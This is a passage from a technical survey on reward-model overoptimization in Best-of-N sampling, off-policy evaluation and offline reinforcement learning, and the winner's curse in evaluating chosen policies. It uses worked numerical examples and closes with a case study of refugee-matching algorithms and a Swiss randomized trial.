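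Too large an N still leads to overoptimization, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant with a second parameter, $M$. It draws N answers and returns one at random from the $N/M$ with the highest scores. With $M = 50$, it is the same as Best-of-50 when N = 50, and it picks at random from the best 100 when N = 5,000. As N grows, the rule approaches the exact solution to a problem with a different penalty. If the policy gives an answer more than $M$ times its reference probability, the penalty subtracts the excess probability times the highest possible reward. Exceeding this cap never increases the objective, so the solution gives the highest-scoring answers as much probability as the cap allows. The rule's regret bound is of order $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + E_M + 1/N$, which improves as N grows.

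The next table applies each method to the three-answer example, using the setting that gives the highest true value.

| Method | Setting | Returns the bad answer | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | $\beta = 0.11$ | 9% | 0.84 |
| Best-of-N | N = 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| Chi-squared penalty | $\beta = 0.15$ | 5% | 0.87 |
| Random choice from the top half | $M = 2$ | 4% | 0.88 |

A developer would not know these settings, and one example is not enough to rank the methods. Sriraman and Block have not tested their variant in experiments and expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune N.

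### Where the two theories disagree

Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared method's regret in win rate can be arbitrarily many times that of their variant, even with the best $\beta$. To see how, suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers are worth 0.011 and almost all the rest are worth 0.010. The reward model scores every answer correctly except one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets a score of 1.

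The pairwise error is only 0.02%. Choosing at random from the top tenth wins about 95% of comparisons with the reference policy, and Best-of-50 wins 94%. The chi-squared method wins no more than half at any $\beta$. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, and a weak one gives the worthless answer too much probability, because the weights depend on the size of the scores and not just their order.

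In the same case, a cautious policy that stays near the reference loses almost no expected reward, because the good answers are worth only 0.001 more than the ordinary ones.

The opposite case is a request for a mathematical proof. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a complete proof worth 1, and the rest are worth less than 0.1. Even with a perfect reward model, Best-of-100 returns the proof only 1% of the time, yet it beats a reference answer 99% of the time. Someone who needs the proof should care about expected reward rather than win rate, and has to search among answers so rare that errors in the scores matter.

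Either measure of error can be small while the other is large. Multiplying every score by 100 greatly increases the squared error but leaves the pairwise error unchanged. Tiny errors among answers of nearly equal value can put many pairs in the wrong order while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee low regret in expected reward. Their theorems are therefore compatible with the 2025 results. A developer has to decide whether the size of an improvement matters or only how often it occurs.

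Win rate also depends on the opponent. If the opponent is another model, Sriraman and Block's bound multiplies the error term by the largest ratio of that model's probabilities to the reference policy's. For whole answers from a much stronger model, that ratio could be enormous, making the bound of little use.

If preferences are circular, there may be no single best answer. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) instead computes a random mixture of the N sampled answers that does as well as possible against whichever of those answers is hardest for it to beat. The method's error bound is proportional to the preference model's error times a measure of coverage. On the TL;DR summaries, it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

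### Measured overoptimization

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization systematically, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As a policy moved away from the reference policy, its gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the two, then levelled off or fell. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect.

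Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a law. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with KL divergence $K$ from the reference can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average. The data impose a second limit, because $m$ comparisons involve at most $2m$ answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Even picking the best of those answers gains at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2m)}$. The achievable gain is therefore of order

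$$\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log m\}}.$$

To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then ran Best-of-N with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward at any N. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log m}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt m$. A line in $\log m$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted significantly worse for the two larger reward models. The $\sqrt{\log m}$ law also held approximately with noisy labels and when a KL penalty replaced Best-of-N.

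By this measure, more data therefore helps very little, since $\sqrt{\log m}$ grows by only 40% when the number of comparisons rises from 600 to 300,000. The law also describes only the peak, which the experiment located using the true reward. The theory does not model the decline after the peak, because it scores answers by their posterior means, which are free of the optimizer's curse.

Overoptimization also occurs in training, where the policy changes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with other language models judging new pairs of stories at each step. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered directly. A fixed 32-billion-parameter evaluator supplied the reference ratings.

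The reasoning judges agreed with the evaluator more often than the direct judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories, but policies trained with direct judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained with a direct judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. By that step, a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had no special training had reached 542.

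Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is evidently a poor predictor of how a judge performs once a policy is optimized against it. The advantage of direct judges is less certain, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and the evaluator was itself a direct judge that may share the preferences and errors of the smaller ones. Raychev and colleagues tried a different evaluator in a limited follow-up, but the results were inconclusive.

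## Decisions over many steps

A doctor who treats a chronic illness chooses a dose at every visit, and each dose affects the patient's condition at the next one. The methods so far assume that earlier actions don't affect later situations, but reinforcement learning drops that assumption. At step $t$ the decision maker sees a situation $x_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new situation $x_{t+1}$. A *trajectory* is a record of this sequence. The value of a policy is the average of $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is at most 1 and gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. Offline reinforcement learning looks for a good policy using only trajectories from a logging policy.

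The plug-in method now has to predict an action's long-run value. Let $Q^\pi(x,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

$$Q^\pi(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid x')\, Q^\pi(x',a')\Big],$$

where $x'$ is the next situation. The best policy's function, $Q^*$, satisfies the same equation with a maximum over $a'$ in place of the average.

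### A maximum at every step

*Fitted Q-iteration* estimates $Q^*$ by repeated regression. Each round predicts $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(x',a')$ from $x$ and $a$, using the previous round's $\hat Q$. The first round covers one step, the second covers two, and so on. Every round after the first takes the maximum of noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse recurs in each of them.

Suppose every situation offers three actions, all truly worth zero, and each regression makes new, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. As in the one-step case, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the next round's targets are too high by that amount, and taking the maximum in that round adds another 0.85. Without discounting, the best action appears to be worth about 8.5 after ten rounds.

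Actions usually lead to situations with different numbers of records, so the overestimates differ and can change the choice. Suppose one action leads to a situation that is worth 0.5 and has many records. Another leads to a rarely visited situation with three actions, each worth zero and estimated with a standard error of 1. The plug-in method values the second situation at 0.85 on average and prefers it about two-thirds of the time. It then also favors actions at earlier steps that lead to that situation.

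Double Q-learning, which Van Hasselt proposed in 2010, uses one estimate to pick the next action and another to value it. This removes the upward bias but can cause underestimates, as splitting the data did in the one-step case.

### Weights that multiply

Inverse propensity weighting needs no value function, but it has to reweight whole sequences of actions. The weight on a trajectory is the product of its one-step weights $w_t = \pi(a_t \mid x_t)/\mu(a_t \mid x_t)$.

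Suppose the logging policy picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and the candidate policy picks the first action 80% of the time. The coverage coefficient is $0.8^2/0.5 + 0.2^2/0.5 = 1.36$ for one step and $1.36^H$ for $H$ steps. The last column below gives the number of trajectories at which reward noise alone produces a standard error of 0.05, assuming a single reward at the end with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

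| Steps | Coverage coefficient | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 136 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 465 |
| 10 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 20 | 469 | 47,000 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | 475 million |

Researchers call this the *curse of horizon*. A common variant of importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which adds some bias but usually reduces the error.

### Three ways to use a value function

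*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) is the plug-in method for evaluating a given policy. It works like fitted Q-iteration, except that each round averages over the actions $\pi$ would take:

$$\hat Q_k \;\text{ predicts }\; r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid x')\, \hat Q_{k-1}(x',a') \;\text{ from } (x,a).$$

The estimated value of the policy is the average of $\hat Q$ over starting situations and the actions $\pi$ takes there. The updates take no maximum, so they don't repeat the optimizer's curse, but it returns when someone picks the policy with the highest estimate from several. FQE doesn't need propensities, but it does need a regression that can represent the target in every round, and records of the situations that $\pi$ would reach.

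Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust score to many steps. Their estimator starts at the end of a trajectory and works backwards. With $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$,

$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_t)\,\hat Q(x_t,a) + w_t\Big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(x_t,a_t)\Big).$$

This is the one-step score with $r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1}$ as the reward, so each step's correction includes the corrections for all later steps.

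In a two-step example, the logging policy picks actions A and B equally often, and the candidate always picks A. The only reward is 1 for a success at the end, and AA succeeds half the time. The model predicts 0.8 everywhere. After AA and a success, the second step's score is $0.8 + 2(1 - 0.8) = 1.2$ and the first step's is $0.8 + 2(1.2 - 0.8) = 1.6$. After AA and a failure, these scores are −0.8 and −2.4. Every other trajectory has a first-step score of 0.8. AA makes up a quarter of the trajectories, so the average first-step score is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.125 \times 1.6 - 0.125 \times 2.4 = 0.5$, the candidate's true value.

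This estimator is unbiased if the propensities are known and $\hat Q$ is fitted on separate data. But even a perfect $\hat Q$ removes only the noise from the logging policy's choice of actions. The weights still multiply the randomness in rewards and in the next situation, and the last column of the table applies even in this ideal case. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can do better if each situation consists of the whole history so far and the analyst assumes nothing else about how situations arise.

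Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show how further assumptions can reduce variance. Without them, the lowest achievable variance is a sum whose terms, in the two-action example, scale as $(1.36\,\gamma^2)^t$. If every step has some randomness, this sum is infinite for any discount factor above about 0.86.

The remedy is to weight situations instead of histories. Suppose the next situation depends only on the current situation and action (the *Markov property*), in the same way at every step. Let $\omega(x)$ be the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ visits situation $x$, divided by the situation's frequency in the records. The estimator that follows from Kallus and Uehara's theory is

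$$\hat V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\hat v(x_1)\big] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega(x_i)\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\Big(r_i + \gamma\,\hat v(x_i') - \hat Q(x_i,a_i)\Big),$$

where $\hat v(x)$ averages $\hat Q(x,a)$ over the policy's actions and $N$ counts single steps. In the two-action example, suppose the situation depends only on the previous action. The weight on a situation is then 1.6 or 0.4, and the coefficient for a situation together with its action is $1.36^2$, or about 1.85, however long the trajectories are.

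The estimate is consistent if either the value function or the weights are right. Its mean squared error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of recorded steps, rather than the number of trajectories, so a single long trajectory may be enough. This requires the influence of the starting state to fade over time and $\omega$ to stay bounded. The analyst also has to estimate $\omega$, which is harder than recording propensities. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) also combines a value function with these weights.

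These weights help only if different histories lead to the same situation. When a language model writes one token at a time, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far. Two answers that differ in an early token never reach the same situation later, so $\omega$ is again a product of one-step ratios.

### Accuracy in early benchmarks

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) made the first broad comparison in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small graphs with two steps to the driving game Enduro with 1,000. They varied the amount of data, the randomness and the difference between the logging and target policies, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows how often some of the estimators came within 10% of the lowest error.

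| Estimator | Near the best | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | 30.0% | Severe misspecification |
| FQE | 23.7% | Random environments, very different policies |
| Visitation weights alone | 19.0% | Many steps, similar policies |
| Step-by-step weighted importance sampling | 4.7% | Few steps, similar policies |

MAGIC blends doubly robust estimates with plug-in estimates, so it can use the correction for part of a trajectory and the model for the rest.

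Plug-in evaluation beat doubly robust evaluation when the environment was random or the two policies differed a lot, even when a simple table of values could represent the truth exactly. In these cases, the doubly robust method's weights multiply the randomness in later situations, as Jiang and Li's theory predicts. Plug-in evaluation also did better on small datasets, and when there were many steps and the analyst had to estimate the propensities. Doubly robust methods caught up as data accumulated and did consistently better when the value model was severely misspecified, for example because its inputs left out part of the situation. In Enduro, no plug-in method convincingly beat simply averaging the logged rewards.

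Voloshin and colleagues also separated the effect of the number of steps from that of the difference between policies. From the same starting point, they increased one or the other until the largest possible product of weights was the same in both cases. Adding steps made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while increasing the difference between policies made them about 100 times less accurate. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a policy is to evaluate.

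These results concern the accuracy of one policy's estimated value. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) also measured whether estimators can rank policies and pick a good one. For each simulated robotics or navigation task, they provided 10 to 96 policies and found each one's true value by running it at least 1,000 times. They scored estimators on absolute error, the correlation between estimated and true rankings, and the regret from choosing the policy with the highest estimate.

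In the first group of tasks, the data had good coverage and the candidate policies were trained on the same data. FQE and learned simulators of the environment clearly beat weighting methods on all three measures. The second group had patchier data and policies trained elsewhere. One version of FQE had the lowest error and regret there, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the whole set of policies better. Regret and rank correlation can disagree because regret depends only on the policy ranked first, whereas rank correlation depends on the order of all the policies.

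All methods did worse in the second group, with a rank correlation of 0.25 against 0.69 in the first. FQE failed by severely overestimating poor policies, and the learned simulator failed by giving all policies similar values. Fu and colleagues withheld the propensities from every method, so the doubly robust estimator had to use estimated ones. Their results may therefore understate how well it performs when the logging policy's probabilities are recorded.

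### Newer comparisons

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests policy selection on five datasets with one-step decisions. Plug-in evaluation picked the best policy more often than inverse propensity weighting did, however the logged data were generated. Results for regret were mixed. With seven candidate policies, inverse propensity weighting had slightly lower regret, although it identified the best policy less often.

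Plug-in evaluation can also fail when it fits the value function by squared error, because a few extreme rewards can dominate the fit. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) used rewards with such extreme outliers that their variance is infinite. In 400 simulations, a method that estimates the whole distribution of returns always came within 0.2 of the true mean, whereas standard value estimation with squared error was often off by more than that.

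Held-out data are less helpful for choosing among fitted value functions than for choosing among ordinary regression models. If an analyst tests how well each candidate $\hat Q(x,a)$ predicts $r + \gamma \hat v(x')$ on new records, the candidate supplies part of its own target and can score well by making that target less variable (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026, *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*).

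For example, suppose the first step leads with equal probability to a situation that gives a reward of 0 or one that gives a reward of 2, after which the episode ends. The correct values are 1 at the start, then 0 or 2. The correct function has an average squared error of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, for a total of 1. A wrong function with values of 1, then 0.5 or 1.5, has an average squared error of 0.25 at each step, for a total of 0.5. The wrong function therefore scores better on the test, even with unlimited data.

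van der Laan and colleagues instead hold a tournament. For each pair of candidates, they multiply the first candidate's prediction errors by the difference between the two functions, average the products over held-out records, take the absolute value and subtract a penalty for how much the functions differ. A candidate's score is its worst result against any rival. Leaving out the penalty, the correct function in the example scores 0, because its errors average zero in every situation. The wrong one scores above zero against it, because its errors at the second step line up with the difference between the functions. In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the new method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament, and on a broader benchmark the two were comparable.

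### An orthogonal estimate of the value function

The doubly robust estimators above correct a single number, the policy's average value. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (Javurek, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2025) corrects the whole function $Q^\pi$, which a doctor would need to compare treatments for one patient. Its DRQ-learner first estimates the propensities, a value function (by FQE, for example) and how much more often $\pi$ would later visit each situation, starting from a given situation and action. It then adds weighted prediction errors to the first value estimate to get a corrected target for each situation and action, and fits a second regression to these targets.

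The loss for the second regression is orthogonal. Apart from the error of an ideal second regression, the squared error of the result is at most of the order of

$$\big(\text{propensity error}^2 + \text{visitation error}^2\big) \times \text{first value error}^2.$$

FQE has no such protection, so errors in its value function enter directly.

Javurek and colleagues tested the learner in two small simulated environments, Taxi and Frozen Lake, with 2,000 to 6,000 trajectories in the main experiments and five repetitions. It had lower error than FQE in most settings, most clearly when the logging and target policies had little overlap. When they restricted the second regression to a linear model, the learner was still best in many settings, but a simpler weighted regression did unusually well when the target policy was nearly random. They measured error in $Q^\pi$ and did not use the estimates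 to choose a policy.

### Pessimism over many steps

Jiang and Li tested pessimism on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They generated candidate policies, penalized each estimated value by a multiple of its standard error, and kept the logging policy unless a candidate's penalized value beat it. Most candidates were good, and using no penalty worked best. When they deliberately trained the candidates to perform badly, smaller penalties led to more harmful choices. At the same penalty, they accepted good policies more readily with doubly robust estimates than with importance sampling, and the choices were about as safe.

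Comparing finished policies this way does not stop the maximum inside each update from exaggerating values. *Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, puts the penalty into the value function itself. In its simplest form, each update minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid x) - \mu(a \mid x)\big)\,Q(x,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\big(Q(x,a) - y\big)^2\Big],$$

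where $y$ is the usual target. The first term lowers the values of actions that the current policy takes more often than the logging policy did, and raises the others. If the function can take any value for each situation and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(x,a) = \bar y(x,a) - \lambda\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)} - 1\right),$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the reduction is $\lambda$ times the one-step coverage coefficient minus 1. This is the chi-squared penalty from the section on sampled answers, applied at every step. In the two-action example it is $0.36\lambda$ per step, so without discounting it adds up to $7.2\lambda$ over 20 steps, while the coverage coefficient of the whole sequence multiplies to 469.

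Developers usually train a version that replaces the average over $\pi$ with a soft maximum over all actions, so it pushes down the values of whichever actions currently rank highest. Kumar and colleagues reported final returns often two to five times those of earlier offline methods.

However, the penalty compares actions within a situation and does not grow when the situation is rare. In the earlier example with two routes, suppose the logging policy spread its choices evenly over three actions in both later situations. A policy that picks one action in each then gets the same penalty of $2\lambda$ in both, and the situation with few records still looks better. A lower confidence bound based on the number of records would correct this.

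### How much passive data can support

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many trajectories any method needs if someone must fix the logging policy in advance, without knowing the environment. With $S$ situations, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best takes at least about

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\epsilon^2}$$

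trajectories in the worst case. The hard problem resembles a combination lock, where only one sequence of actions leads to the reward. With two actions and 20 steps, random logging finds the right sequence about once in a million attempts, and no analysis can recover a combination that nobody tried. The number of situations limits the exponent because a policy that depends only on the current situation has just one choice to make in each. With five situations, the exponential factor is at most $2^4 = 16$, however many steps there are.

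A uniformly random logging policy is the best choice in this worst case. Even if the analyst starts from a good logging policy, with regret of only $2\epsilon$, halving that regret can take exponentially many trajectories. If the analyst can sample any situation and action directly, as in a simulator, the number of records needed grows only polynomially.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues prove that both the plug-in method and a pessimistic method come within polynomial factors of the lower bound when the logging policy is uniform. They expect pessimism to have no major worst-case advantage, although the two upper bounds do not show that the methods need exactly the same amount of data. These findings extend the one-step minimax result, where pessimism also had no worst-case advantage and helped mainly when the data covered a good policy.

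That condition affects how to interpret the successes of conservative Q-learning and similar methods. Xiao and colleagues observe that promising results in offline reinforcement learning almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data, which they consider unrealistic, favour pessimism. They also cite evidence that a single cautious improvement on the logging policy does surprisingly well on the same benchmarks. A single improvement maximizes over estimated values only once, so errors have less chance to build up.

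On a fixed problem with good coverage, the plug-in method can nevertheless improve quickly. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, carry the margin argument over to many steps. The regret of a policy equals the sum of what its actions lose, measured by $Q^*$, in the situations it visits. If $\hat Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$ everywhere and near-ties are rare in those situations, the one-step bound gives

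$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{c\,(2\varepsilon)^{1+\alpha}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For fitted Q-iteration with a correct linear model, their results imply regret of order $1/n$ in typical cases. With finitely many situations and actions, regret shrinks exponentially once the errors are too small to change the order of the actions. The combination lock is consistent with these rates because each lock length is a different problem. For any given length, regret eventually falls fast, but the number of trajectories needed before it starts to fall grows exponentially with the length.

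## Measuring the value of the policy that was chosen

People who adopt a new policy usually want to know how much better it is than the old one. *Model-based evaluation* uses the plug-in estimate, while *model-free evaluation* reweights recorded outcomes using the propensities. Doubly robust evaluation counts as model-free when the propensities are known, because errors in the model then don't bias the estimate.

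Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fit a model to data, use it to optimize a decision and report the improvement. A language model screened 875 abstracts, and the researchers checked the 111 papers that passed. Of the 55 that met the criteria, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model used to choose it. To support their estimates, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited its stability across samples. Only four fitted the evaluation model to separate data. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the search over policies.

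### An accurate model that promises a false gain

Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which accuracy, random assignment and sample splitting all fail to prevent a false gain. Doses range from 0 to 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 at no dose to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls linearly to 0 at a dose of 1. An experiment assigns doses uniformly at random, and the analyst has unlimited, noiseless records.

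The analyst fits a line through the origin. If $f(t)$ is the outcome at dose $t$ and the peak is at $t_0$, the least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,f(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \frac{100\,(1+t_0)/6}{1/3} = 50\,(1+t_0) = 99.5.$$

The line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, and its root mean squared error is 5.8. Its highest prediction is 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is 0. Random dosing averages 50, so the analyst reports that the policy gains 49.5 over random dosing when it actually loses 50. A second model fitted to new records would be the same line, so splitting the sample would not change this result.

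Weighting would expose the error. It can assess a policy that picks a random dose between 0.99 and 1, though not one exact dose, which has probability zero. The line predicts an average outcome of 99 for this policy. The true average is 50, no better than random dosing. Among 10,000 records, about 100 have doses in this range. They all have equal weight, so the weighted estimate is their average outcome, which is 50 with a standard error of about 3.

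A model family that contains the truth can also produce a false gain. In another of the paper's examples, an agency places refugees in town A or town B, and nearly everyone in the records went to B. Suppose the outcome is $10x$ in both towns, where $x$ is a personal trait with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so placement makes no difference. The model has one coefficient for $x$ and another for the extra effect of $x$ in B. The records mostly determine the sum of the two coefficients, which is 10. Ridge regression penalizes squared coefficients, so it pulls the estimates toward 5 and 5 and away from the true values of 10 and 0.

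The fitted model is correct for B but predicts $5x$ in A. Someone with $x = -1$ appears to do better in A (−5) than in B (−10), so the policy sends everyone with a negative $x$ to A. The model's estimate of the average gain is $10/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about 2, but the true gain is zero. A ridge regression on new data would shrink the coefficient in the same way. This bias would eventually disappear if A's share of the records stayed fixed and the penalty shrank as the sample grew. In the paper's construction, A becomes rarer as records accumulate, so the bias persists.

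### What a second sample removes

When the records are split between two reward models, model $k$'s error for policy $\pi$ can be written as $B(\pi) + N_k(\pi)$. The bias $B$ comes from misspecification or regularization and is the same for both models, while the noise $N_k$ depends on the records used to fit model $k$. A search that uses model 1 favours policies for which $B + N_1$ is high. Model 2's noise is independent of that search, so it averages to zero for the chosen policy, but model 2's estimate still contains $B$.

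Suppose ten policies are equally good, both models share biases that vary across policies with a standard deviation of 1, and each model adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. On average, the first model overestimates the value of the policy it scores highest by 2.2, and the second model overestimates that policy's value by 1.1. With unlimited records, the noise disappears and both models overestimate the chosen policy's value by 1.5, so splitting the records doesn't reduce the error.

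The analyst can avoid both problems by choosing the policy on one part of the data and computing an inverse-propensity or doubly robust estimate of its value on the rest. The held-out records were not used to choose the policy, so their noise cannot have affected the choice. Both estimates use recorded outcomes, and if the propensities are known, errors in the reward model do not bias either one.

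This guarantee requires coverage and undistorted labels, and it applies to one policy chosen in advance. If the analyst evaluates twenty policies on the held-out records and reports the best result, that result tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

### Refugee matching

Where a government first places refugees can affect whether they find work. In 2018, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed using a fitted model to match refugees to locations, and they estimated large gains in employment with model-based evaluation. Bastani and colleagues simulated a version of the American problem in which no matching can help. Each person's chance of finding work is the average of a personal effect and a location effect, and the number of places in each location is fixed. Matching can raise employment only if some people do better in particular locations, and in this simulation each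 location's effect is the same for everyone. For example, if two refugees have personal effects of 0.6 and 0.2, and two locations with one place each have effects of 0.5 and 0.1, the expected number of jobs is 0.7 whichever refugee goes where.

Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimized the placement of 1,000 others, repeating the evaluation on 250 test sets. The false gain of around 60%, mentioned earlier, came from boosted decision trees, the kind of model used in 2018. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. A penalized logistic regression and a random forest produced smaller false gains. Evaluating the policy with models fitted to resampled records removed most of the forest's false gain and part of the boosted trees', but none of the logistic regression's. They warn against ranking the models on this evidence, because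 other versions of the simulation gave different results.

Inverse propensity weighting was right on average but very noisy. The policy fills each location in proportion to its past share, so the coverage coefficient is 43, the number of locations, whatever their sizes. With 1,000 refugees and an employment rate of 34%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Even a true 30% relative gain in employment would be about one standard error. Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" problem, in which there are enough records to fit a convincing model but too few to check the policy chosen with it.

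They sent this criticism to the refugee-matching researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), which reports model-free estimates from the records of an American resettlement agency that had assigned people nearly at random. The next table gives some of the estimated gains in employment, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The observed employment rate was about 34%.

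| Data and assignment | Model-based | Inverse propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Same, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Newer data and models, all cases placed at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer data and models, cases placed as they arrive | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

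The model-based estimates are not consistently higher than the others, and Bansak and colleagues conclude that they show no evidence of a winner's curse. They suggest that their models shrink predictions towards the average and may therefore understate the differences between locations. The results are good evidence against a false gain as uniform as the one in the simulation, but the intervals are wide enough that the models could still overstate the gain substantially. On the original data without pooling, the doubly robust interval includes both zero gain and a gain far above the model's estimate. The rows also share many records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

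A randomized trial measures a policy's value directly. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such trial of refugee matching. Between 2020 and 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly assigned about 2,000 refugee cases, each a person or family, either to the canton the algorithm recommended or to one chosen by an approximation of the usual procedure. Placement officers and refugees did not know which method was used. Both groups had identical quotas for each canton, so any gain had to come from better matching. The algorithm raised the share of months in work over three years by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), from 22.3%.

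The 2018 paper used a model to estimate that its policy would raise third-year employment in Switzerland by 11 percentage points. The closest figure from the trial is a gain of 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5) in employment in the 36th month. Optimistic bias in the model may explain some of the difference, but the trial also tested a more limited policy, which had to balance nationalities across cantons, place cases as they arrived and use fewer facts about each person.

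The trial's researchers also calculated the deployed model's predictions for its own placements. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, it predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months in work, and the measured gain was 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7). For those placed in 2020 and 2021, it also predicted a gain, but the measured effects were indistinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, which changed the labour market after the first models were trained. They did not plan this comparison of periods in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Model-free evaluation on pre-pandemic records would also have missed the change, because it estimates a policy's value under past conditions.

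### Corrections that keep the full sample

Setting records aside for evaluation leaves fewer for choosing the policy. Some methods use all the records to choose the policy and then correct its estimated value for the bias introduced by selection.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, ask what an estimate means given that it came first. Suppose the estimates are independent and normal with standard error $\sigma$, the winner's is $\hat v$ and the runner-up's is $L$. The winner's estimate must exceed $L$, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off below $L$. A corrected estimate is the true value $v$ for which $\hat v$ would be the median of that distribution:

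$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((\hat v - v)/\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((L - v)/\sigma\big)} = \frac12.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and a winning estimate of 3, the corrected value is 2.97 if the runner-up's estimate is 1, 2.69 if it is 2, and −0.3 if it is 2.8. When the top two estimates are close, the correction is therefore very large and the interval very wide.

A simpler approach is to use intervals that hold for all options at once, and so for the winner too. For ten independent options, such an interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Andrews and co-authors combine the two approaches in a hybrid interval, which limits the width when the top estimates are close. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the hybrid was more stable than resampling methods, but its intervals were wider than necessary.

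These methods assume that each option's estimate is unbiased and approximately normal, with a known or well-estimated covariance. That assumption is reasonable for the average outcomes in an experiment with a few treatments, or for inverse-propensity estimates of a short list of rules. Bastani and colleagues point out that a fitted model's predictions for individuals generally don't satisfy it. The correction would therefore not remove the model's bias.

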